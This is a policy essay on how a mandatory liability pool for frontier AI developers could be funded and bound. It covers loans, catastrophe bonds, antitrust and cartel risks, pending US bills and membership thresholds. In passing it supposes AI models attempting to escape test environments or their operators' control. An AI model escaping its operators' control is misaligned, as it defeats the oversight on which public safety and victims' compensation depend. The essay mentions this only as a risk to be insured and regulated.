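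A public lender could remove much of the conflict between victims and members by paying victims immediately and collecting from the members over time. If it lent $100 billion at 4.5% and the members repaid $14.2 billion a year, they would clear the debt in under nine years. The FDIC has a $100 billion credit line with the Treasury for this purpose, and reactor owners could get a similar advance if Congress agreed to one. Unlike with a backstop, taxpayers get the money back from a loan, as long as the borrowers survive.

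AI developers are less certain to survive than banks. After a catastrophe, Congress might ban the product whose revenue would repay the loan. The lender would have a financial reason to oppose restrictions needed for public safety, since each month of a ban would make repayment less likely. Keeping the loan in the Treasury and the power to halt models in a separate agency would reduce this conflict but not end it, because the same president and Congress oversee both. Members might also expect the government to forgive the debt of companies it considers strategically important. A claim on the members' assets that ranks ahead of shareholders and other lenders would make forgiveness harder.

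### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from people with no connection to AI. Investors buy the bond, and their money goes into a safe account while they collect interest and a yearly premium. If the specified disaster happens before the bond expires, the pool keeps the money. Otherwise, investors get it back. Investors can't default on the payout because the money is already in the account.

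For a $5 billion bond with a 1% yearly chance of paying out, investors lose $50 million a year on average. They might ask for a premium of about $250 million a year because the risk is unfamiliar. Most existing catastrophe bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and the whole market was somewhat over $50 billion in 2025, so a $100 billion AI bond is not feasible. Investors also like these bonds because a hurricane in Florida doesn't usually bring down the stock market. An AI catastrophe could well do so, so they would want a higher premium.

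The trigger for a payout is also hard to write. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to provide money to poor countries in a pandemic. The bonds paid out about $132.5 million in the spring of 2020, after Covid-19 had met conditions on deaths, spread and timing, by which time it had reached most of the world. An AI bond would need a rule for deciding that a model caused the harm, and investors with $5 billion at stake would dispute its wording. A simpler trigger, such as total insured losses from a named cyberattack, would pay faster but might not cover the event that happens.

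A bond that paid the first $5 billion of the members' bill would weaken their incentive to monitor one another. Bondholders could not make up for this, since they have no access to the developers and can do little to prevent an accident. The bond would do less damage above the members' own limit, where it would pay only after they had paid everything they owed.

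## Would a pool become a cartel?

Even in a solvent pool, rival developers would have to agree on what inspectors examine, what counts as safe, and how much each member pays. Sceptics expect these discussions to produce a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit competition among themselves. Their concern covers four harms, each made more likely by different features of a pool.

### Four harms

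Most of the argument in 2026 has been about agreements to slow down. Developers spend heavily on training partly because their rivals do. If five developers each spent an extra $10 billion a year to keep up, and all agreed to stop, each would save that money without losing customers. The public would wait longer for better models. The agreement might also prevent a catastrophe, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the savings or the safety benefit had persuaded the members. A pool makes such an agreement easier if it can withdraw a member's cover until that member delays a model.

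Charging members by revenue also discourages growth, but only slightly. If each of five members has a 1% chance per year of leaving $80 billion in liabilities unpaid, the pool would pay an average of $4 billion a year, or about 2.5% of the $160 billion in AI revenue assumed for the four companies in the previous section.

Members might also agree not to exceed the pool's safety standard. Suppose the standard requires a test environment that stops 80% of escape attempts, and one member could build one that stops 95%. The other members would prefer that it didn't, because customers and courts might then expect 95% from everyone. A pass-or-fail certificate encourages such an agreement because members get no credit for exceeding the minimum. INPO's grades do give that credit, at least in front of other chief executives.

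A pool can hurt small rivals through its terms of entry. In the previous section's example, a bank guarantee for a $25 billion share cost $250 million a year. That is about 0.1% of Meta's yearly revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $1 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, the start-up would owe about $140 million after a $100 billion loss, and its guarantee would cost $1.4 million a year. Harm to small rivals is hard to prove, because keeping out a reckless company can be the right decision.

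Finally, inspection gives members a reason to collect one another's release dates, training methods and computing plans. A developer that learns a rival's next model won't be ready until autumn can raise its prices until then without any agreement. American courts already face a similar problem with software that recommends prices. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an appeals court revived claims over shared pricing software, with emphasis on allegations about nonpublic data and common recommendations. An inspector who held five developers' plans and advised all of them would be in a similar position.

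| Harm | Pool feature that invites it | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Slower output | Members can withdraw cover until a rival delays a model | A public body decides on any joint delay |
| A ceiling on safety | One pass-or-fail standard | Graded ratings and a written right to exceed the standard |
| Exclusion of small rivals | Equal shares, flat fees, incumbents voting on entry | Charges by size and an outside appeal |
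| Exchange of secrets | Inspectors on loan, full reports to every member | Permanent staff, with members seeing only what affects their exposure |

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of proposals to slow AI development that courts apply it in two ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets, or cut output purely to limit competition, are illegal per se, which means defendants can't justify them by showing benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

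A developer that slows down on its own doesn't break antitrust rules. For example, section 1 of the Sherman Act wouldn't apply if Anthropic decided by itself to delay training its next model by six weeks. The legal risk arises when two developers agree to wait.

A good motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry couldn't argue in court that competition itself was harmful. Developers who said competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. A joint testing laboratory has a better defence because it produces something its members might not produce alone.

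Expelling a member isn't automatically illegal. When a buying cooperative expelled an office-supply shop, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that the rule of reason applied unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. A pool would control something developers needed to compete if the law required them to have liability cover and nobody else sold it.

Competitors can also use a standards body to shut out a rival. In 1980 steel producers packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to stop it from approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring, and won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court sided with it even though the vote had followed the association's rules. An AI pool therefore couldn't rely on correct procedure alone to protect its decisions about who qualifies.

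### The insurance exemption

In 1944 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the "business of insurance" to the extent that states regulate it. The exemption lets insurers share data on losses and agree on standard policies, although Congress removed it for health insurance in 2021.

Whether the exemption applies depends on the activity, whichever company carries it out. Courts ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only the insurance industry. Premium-setting by a developer-owned mutual would probably qualify. An agreement among the same developers to delay their models wouldn't, even if the mutual's board negotiated it. A pool with no policies and no advance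 premiums might not count as insurance at all.

Insurers also lose the exemption if they boycott, coerce or intimidate. The Supreme Court interpreted that limit narrowly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). In that case, nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers of forcing changes to the standard business liability policy, including less cover for pollution. The organisation that wrote the policy is now part of Verisk, which has written the new AI exclusions.

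The Court held that insurers who jointly refuse to sell cover except on certain terms aren't boycotting anyone, because they are only bargaining over those terms. It becomes a boycott when they refuse unrelated business to apply pressure. The plaintiffs alleged threats of that kind in some of their claims, so those claims could go forward.

Under this rule, a developers' mutual could probably refuse to cover a member that shut out its inspectors. If the other members also refused to sell computing power to that developer, that would probably be a boycott. This is plausible because Google, a likely member of any pool, supplies Anthropic with computing power.

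### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, the act also limits winning plaintiffs to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

That difference could decide whether inspections are worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $40 million inspection saved four peers $100 million a year, a gain of $60 million. Suppose the peers also face a 5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit in which customers prove $500 million of damage, perhaps because the inspection delayed a product. Triple damages would cost the peers an average of $75 million a year and wipe out the gain. Single damages would cost an average of $25 million, leaving a gain of $35 million.

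The Act doesn't protect most restrictions on a member's own separate research, so it offers little help with a slowdown. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that notification seldom suits AI safety work, because researchers need to warn one another quickly and without formal contracts. This objection is weaker for a pool, which would have a written agreement and a common inspector. Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop standards, though not the companies taking part, so it might help the planned Standards Authority.

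### Europe

The European Union's treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring enough benefit to consumers and restrict no more than they need to. Until March 2017, insurers had a block exemption, an advance approval for pools that met set conditions. The last version covered pools with up to 20% of their market, or 25% for reinsurance, and exempted pools for new kinds of risk from the market-share limit for three years. An AI catastrophe might have counted as a new risk. The European Commission let the exemption lapse after concluding that insurers no longer needed it, so insurers now have to judge for themselves whether a pool is legal.

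The Commission's decisions on shipowners' clubs are a closer precedent, since those clubs share large claims for harm to others. In 1999 it accepted the sharing of claims because no club could offer such high cover alone. But it objected to the amount of cover the clubs had agreed to provide, and they cut the common limit from about $18 billion to $4.25 billion. The clubs' rules also limited how far one club could undercut another to win a shipowner. Once the clubs agreed to compete on their own running costs, the Commission allowed these rules for ten years. It investigated again in 2010 and closed the case in 2012 without taking action.

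The 1999 reasoning supports a pool that covers only what a developer can't pay. No developer could insure an $80 billion gap alone, so sharing it does little to reduce competition. A pool that also set the terms for a developer's ordinary claims would be harder to defend.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaner diesel engines. For more than five years the carmakers' engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. The companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and they exchanged sensitive information. This assured each company that the others wouldn't clean the exhaust much beyond the legal requirement.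 Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

It was the Commission's first cartel case based only on holding back technical development, with no price-fixing. The Justice Department had brought a similar case against American carmakers in 1969 over smog controls, and settled it the same year.

The Commission accepted some of the German engineers' cooperation, namely common standards for the fluid's quality and the filler neck, and joint development of dosing software. AI developers could likewise share a test for escapes or a fix for a flaw without agreeing on how much safety is enough. The carmakers' case is also a warning about ordinary technical meetings, because the participants were engineers discussing a real environmental problem.

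### The 2026 argument over a waiver

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that some useful coordination on pace is "legally challenging, and will require government support", which a footnote said could mean government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman evidently thought OpenAI could act without a waiver, but his remark doesn't make clear how far.

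Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on September 18, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan points out that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead anyway as evidence of intent. Asking for permission in public and then acting without it may therefore be riskier than doing either alone. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the case was still at a preliminary stage in late October, with the plaintiffs opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the suit and go to arbitration.

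Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as quoted in a legal briefing on Mondaq. He meant that large companies might be protecting themselves from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who then ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

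Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures, while *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

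Cohere's chief executive has accused the large developers of forming a cartel, which fits Ferguson's worry. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in saying so, but companies that a pool might exclude are also the most likely to notice unfair terms. The accusation is more useful as a warning about the terms of entry than as evidence that a cartel already exists.

Supporters of an exemption have evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a rival's answers. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify Chinese distillation of their models, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped develop the legislation it recommends,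 and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption.

### The Banks–Schiff carve-out

Congress has been considering a narrower exemption since before Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect developers that share information or help one another against listed dangers, such as AI that helps build biological weapons or escapes its operators' control.

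The later bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model, if the developers first sent the Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The July 13 version covered only exchanges of information and help for planning a joint delay.

Developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the dangers overall.

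*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the section on sharing information and help, so joint delays depend on the other safeguards. The bill also keeps the notices secret, so a small company harmed by a delay might never see the reasons for it.

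Most of a liability pool's work would fall outside the bill. An inspector's report on a security flaw might qualify for protection, but if the pool also used the report to set a member's share of costs, a court might decide that this financial purpose removed the protection. An agreement on premiums could look like price-fixing, and withdrawing cover from a member that refused inspection could look like a boycott.

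The carve-out's fate was still uncertain at the start of December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured it in the defence bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations. The word "sought" in the title suggests that its place was no longer safe. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still pushing to add other AI measures to the year-end defence bill. If the separate bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

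### Clearance, exemption or mandate

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A review often takes months, so it suits a common inspector, whose design changes slowly, but not an urgent warning. General guidance would be quicker to use once it existed, and Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop consumers or state governments from suing, although courts might find the guidance persuasive.

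A narrow exemption would give a defence against those suits too. Its weakness is that developers would decide what to do and the government would check afterwards, if at all. Under a supervised mandate, Congress would require the pool, and a regulator would approve its rules before they took effect, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with most of FINRA's.

| Remedy | Protection from private suits | Oversight | Main weakness |
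|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or guidance | Little | Justice Department or FTC | Officials can change their minds |
| Narrow exemption | Yes, if members prove their purpose | Notice before a joint delay | Doesn't cover premiums or penalties |
| Supervised mandate | Broad for required or approved acts | Regulator approves the rules | Needs a regulator able to judge them |

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers another option. It lets the federal government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could cover an emergency pause with officials present,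 but a pool that has to inspect its members for decades needs more permanent legal protection.

### If a statute imposes the pool

Supporters of a pool can reply that a statute would remove much of the danger of a cartel. Reactor owners don't negotiate their maximum retrospective premium, because Congress sets it. If a law likewise required AI developers to join a pool and fixed their shares of the cost, they would have no shares to negotiate, and incumbents couldn't keep out a company that the law required to join.

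This reply is convincing for the assessments, but the developers' agreements on inspections, standards and delays are more likely to break antitrust law. Friedman would let developers choose how to monitor one another, so they would still make those agreements themselves. His proposed exemption would have to cover the agreements, and writing it would raise the same difficulties as the Schiff–Banks bill.

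Letting a board of developers set the rules wouldn't automatically solve the problem. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told beauticians and others to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could claim the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. That rule concerns state bodies, so it would matter directly if California created a pool. Congress has the same reason to require real supervision.

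A pool also gives its members a new reason to want less competition. If one developer doubles its sales and its yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 2%, four peers that would each owe $20 billion after a catastrophe can each expect to pay another $200 million a year. They could reasonably ask the developer to grow more slowly, and it could ask the same of them for the same reason. To tell requests that reduce danger from those that only protect sales, a regulator would need nearly as much knowledge as it would need to run the inspections itself.

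An American statute would also have limited force abroad. In the Hartford Fire case, the London reinsurers argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain. The Supreme Court answered that British law hadn't required that conduct, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws. The European Commission could make the same argument against American developers if American law merely permitted them to delay a model together.

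## Which developers could a mandatory pool bind?

The owner of an American reactor cannot easily leave the Price-Anderson pool, because its NRC licence requires membership and the reactor cannot be moved abroad. A company needs no such licence to train an AI model. It can also rent computers abroad and publish a finished model for anyone to download. A law creating a pool for AI developers would therefore need a clear test for membership and a way to penalise developers that refuse to join.

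### What could a government withhold?

Restricting access to customers is probably the strongest way to make developers join. Congress could forbid developers outside the pool from selling to Americans, and OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly give up that market. A sales ban would do much less about models that people can download for free.

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But none of the three laws requires a licence, so the states cannot revoke one when a developer disobeys.

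The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Fines for violations could reach $10 million a day. This power comes close to the NRC's power to close a plant, but it wouldn't help a pool collect unpaid assessments, because failing to pay isn't a catastrophic risk.

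The government could also bind developers through chips and cloud contracts. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. The department could make pool membership a condition of such approvals, but buyers can get round export rules. In November it blacklisted Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and issued a rule on Chinese developers that rent such chips through data centres abroad. A ban on renting computing power to non-members would hurt start-ups more than Google or Meta, which own their data centres.

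Making pool membership a condition of government contracts would put less pressure on developers to join. In the earlier example, each member of a five-developer pool would pay an average of $800 million a year. A developer that made $200 million a year from federal contracts would rather lose them than join.

### Whom do existing laws cover?

A pool could borrow its definition of a frontier developer from these laws, though none of them creates a pool. The main test is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, that number is six times the model's parameters times the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which meets the European Union's threshold but not the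 American ones.

| Law | Operations used in training | Size of company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500m revenue in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027; some duties from 2028 |
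| EU AI Act, systemic-risk category | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | Large: over $50m revenue and at least $1bn of AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5bn and at least $10bn | Bill in committee |

Law firms disagree about which developers New York's law covers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an additional requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's tests as the same as those in Illinois. New York rewrote its law this year, which may explain the difference.

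California's revenue test exempts smaller developers from only some requirements. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information about its models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The European test is the most flexible. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A pool could use the same power to include a small but dangerous model, but a company that might owe $20 billion because of an official's judgment would challenge that judgment in court.

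A threshold fixed at a set number of operations will cover the wrong companies as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the American laws would no longer cover its developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They might need to do both, because spending on training is also growing. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

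### Where the federal bills stand

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September 9.

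As introduced, the bill would pre-empt, or override, state laws that impose new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let states keep more protective laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but she hadn't published the full text ten days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January. If this bill or the Banks–Schiff bill hasn't passed by then, it would have to start again.

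An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's wording could reach all three frontier laws.

No federal statute overrides these state laws yet, but the administration has tried other means, listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Political pressure has also affected state legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits were pending. A Utah bill with the same thresholds as California's failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband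 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The original FRONTIER Act could weaken a state-created pool. A law that only divided the cost of accidents among developers would probably survive, since none of the three areas covers damages. But a requirement to admit the pool's inspectors would probably fail, because it concerns outside assessment. California could then make developers pay for one another's accidents but could not give them the right to inspect one another. Trahan's revision would probably avoid this if California's rule were judged more protective.

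### Twelve developers

The next table applies the tests to twelve developers. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so the answers on operations are judgments based on the companies' size and their models' abilities.

| Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500m | More than 10²⁵ operations | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Very likely | Yes | Very likely | Exact computing figures |
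| OpenAI | Very likely | Yes | Very likely | Exact computing figures |
| Anthropic | Very likely | Yes | Very likely | Exact computing figures |
| Meta | Likely | Yes | Very likely | Computing used for its newest models |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Very likely | Yes, with affiliates | Very likely | Exact computing figures |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Yes | Likely | Computing used for its own models, as distinct from OpenAI's |
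| Mistral (France) | Unclear | Unclear | Likely | Audited revenue and computing |
| Cohere (Canada) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Audited revenue and computing |
| Alibaba (China) | Unclear | Yes | Likely | Computing used for its largest models |
| Xiaomi (China) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Computing used for its models |
| DeepSeek (China) | Unclear | Unclear | Likely | Revenue and total computing |
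| Moonshot AI (China) | Unclear | Unclear | Likely | Revenue and total computing |

The state tests clearly cover five developers, the same number as in the earlier pool examples. The revenue test measures ability to pay better than it measures danger. Xiaomi meets it because it sells phones and cars, while DeepSeek might fall short despite having a more capable model. A pool that used this test for membership would leave out developers that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, and their victims would need help most.

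A better rule would make every developer above the computing threshold a member and use revenue only to set its share. The pool or a regulator would need the power to demand training records to apply this rule, because a company just below the threshold has good reason to be vague about how much computing it used.

### Models that others modify or steal

Anyone can modify an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. Suppose a stranger removes the safeguards from a member's open-weight model and uses it to cause $100 billion of harm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, the original trainer doesn't count as the developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. The person who modified it counts only if they meet the definition of a developer. If a pool copied this rule and the stranger didn't meet the definition,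 victims could claim from the pool only by showing that the original developer was also liable. If the stranger counted as a member, the other members would owe nearly the whole $100 billion for harm caused by someone they didn't know.

The law could hold the original developer responsible instead. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for what third parties do if the operators' security was inadequate. Similarly, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would by default also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

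The main objection to binding developers of open-weight models is that they can't supervise or recall a model after publishing it, but they publish knowing this, and other members could inspect the model beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer, and then the pool, pay for misuse that good testing would have revealed before release. The drawbacks would be more arguments in court about what testers should have found, and probably fewer open-weight models from members while outsiders kept publishing theirs.

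A stolen model is an easier case. The developer didn't choose to release it, but it controlled the model's security, which other members could have checked. Members would also want to know about a theft before anyone got hurt. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any theft of a frontier model's parameters. The Illinois amendment counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury, which would be too late for the pool.

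### Developers abroad

A Chinese developer with American users would fall under the state laws, but a court might be unable to collect from it. If DeepSeek owed $5 billion after an accident and kept its money in China, the American members would probably pay its share. A law could require it to deposit security in advance. At the 1% fee assumed earlier, a bank guarantee for $5 billion would cost $50 million a year. A developer that earned less than that from Americans would leave the market, but people could still download its open-weight models.

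American companies that host those models are easier to reach. Congress could require cloud companies that sell access to an outsider's model to join the pool in the outsider's place. The host could then refuse models it couldn't test. People could still run the models on their own computers.

The United States may also become less able to use chips to influence Chinese developers. Lau and colleagues describe a bill that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or providing remote access to them. The ban might slow Chinese developers, but the United States could no longer offer them these chips in return for joining a pool.

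Victims may also be abroad. Suppose an American model causes $100 billion of harm, $60 billion of it in Europe. If the pool pays only American victims, it covers at most $40 billion, and members' savings from monitoring fall by 60%. If it pays everyone, it needs rules for judgments from foreign courts. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that countries differ in their standards of compensation and their courts' capacity, and that the law is unsettled when, for example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a faulty medical chatbot on an American open-weight model.

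### Joining and leaving

A start-up can be dangerous before it has any revenue. If one began training a frontier model in March 2027 and earned $100 million that year and $800 million in 2028, the states' heavier duties would not apply until January 2029, nearly two years after training began. The FRONTIER Act would reassess developers every month and count spending as well as revenue, so it would treat the start-up as large once it had spent $1 billion and earned more than $50 million. But a start-up that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would fall outside the higher tiers. A pool should therefore admit developers when they start training and charge them little until they have money.

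A member can also leave by selling its AI business. In the earlier test, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta each owed $25 billion after a start-up caused $100 billion of harm. If Meta had first sold its models and laboratory to a buyer that could pay only $1 billion, the other three would owe $33 billion each. FRONTIER Act orders would bind a developer's successors, and a pool could copy that rule, but the buyer still couldn't pay Meta's share. The pool would have to keep Meta liable until the buyer posted equivalent security or a regulator released Meta. The NRC has similar control over reactor owners, which is why San Onofre Unit 1 still belongs to their pool.

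How a law defines the companies it covers can make leaving easier or harder. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that sold its business would still be covered, though it would drop out of the larger tiers as its old spending passed out of the 36-month window. The Illinois amendment uses "trains", so a company that had stopped training might argue that it was no longer covered.

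### Harm that appears after a member leaves

Suppose developers A, B, C, D and E belong to a pool in 2027, when A releases a model with a hidden flaw. E leaves in 2029, and F and G join in 2030. In 2031 the flaw causes a disaster that leaves $80 billion in damages unpaid.

| Who pays | Members charged | Each owes |
|---|---|---|
| Members when A released the model | B, C, D, E | $20bn |
| Members when the harm occurred | B, C, D, F, G | $16bn |

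Charging the members of 2027 gives a reason to inspect the model to the developers who could do so before its release, which F and G could not. It also prevents E from avoiding the charge by leaving. But E might have no money by 2031, so it would have to provide security or pay a settlement when it left, as shipowners do when they leave their clubs. The rule would still cover A's victims if A had left too.

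The release date is harder to determine than the example suggests, because developers keep changing models after release. A pool could treat each substantial change as a new release, a concept that the FRONTIER Act already uses for its reports.

The pool's coverage would also need a time limit, or members could face claims indefinitely. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the limit could be a few years after the developer switches it off. An open-weight model has no switch-off date, so the limit could be a fixed period, such as ten years, after which victims might have to rely on the government.

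### A small pool or a large one?

Adding members to a pool raises much more money only if the new members are rich. Suppose five developers can each pay $20 billion, which is enough to cover a $100 billion disaster. Adding 15 start-ups that can each pay $500 million would raise another $7.5 billion. Inspecting those start-ups would cost $600 million a year, at $40 million each.

The reason to admit the start-ups is that one of them might cause the disaster. If one did, it would pay its $500 million, and the five large developers would each owe about $18.6 billion if shares reflected ability to pay. If inspecting a start-up cut its yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the other members would together save about $199 million a year, five times the cost. If it cut the chance by only 0.02 points, they would save $20 million, half the cost. So the pool should choose members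 by how dangerous their models are, even if the smaller members pay little.

In a pool of twenty, members monitor one another less well than in a pool of five, for the reasons Stiglitz gave about lending groups, and more of them could leak what inspectors find. A common inspector would help with both problems.

The pool could instead include rich companies that supply developers, such as Nvidia and Amazon. Three such suppliers paying $20 billion each would add $60 billion without adding another start-up to inspect. Price-Anderson protects a reactor's suppliers without charging them, so charging AI suppliers would be new, and they would pass some of the cost on through higher prices.

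### Harm done by outsiders

Friedman's proposal would charge members only for harm that another frontier AI company causes. If a company below the threshold caused a catastrophe, members would owe nothing through the pool. The pool would still cover a member that shared the blame, for example because the outsider built its product on the member's model.

A legislature could also make members pay for harm caused by outsiders. British motor insurers, for example, jointly fund compensation for people hit by uninsured drivers. If outsiders had a 0.5% yearly chance of leaving $100 billion in damages unpaid, five members would each pay an average of $100 million a year. Victims would gain, but members couldn't inspect the outsiders, so the payments would do little to prevent accidents. They would also make membership more expensive, giving developers more reason to stay just below the threshold.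 Unless Congress is willing to pay for such harm itself, whether victims receive anything will depend on whether the developer responsible is a member.
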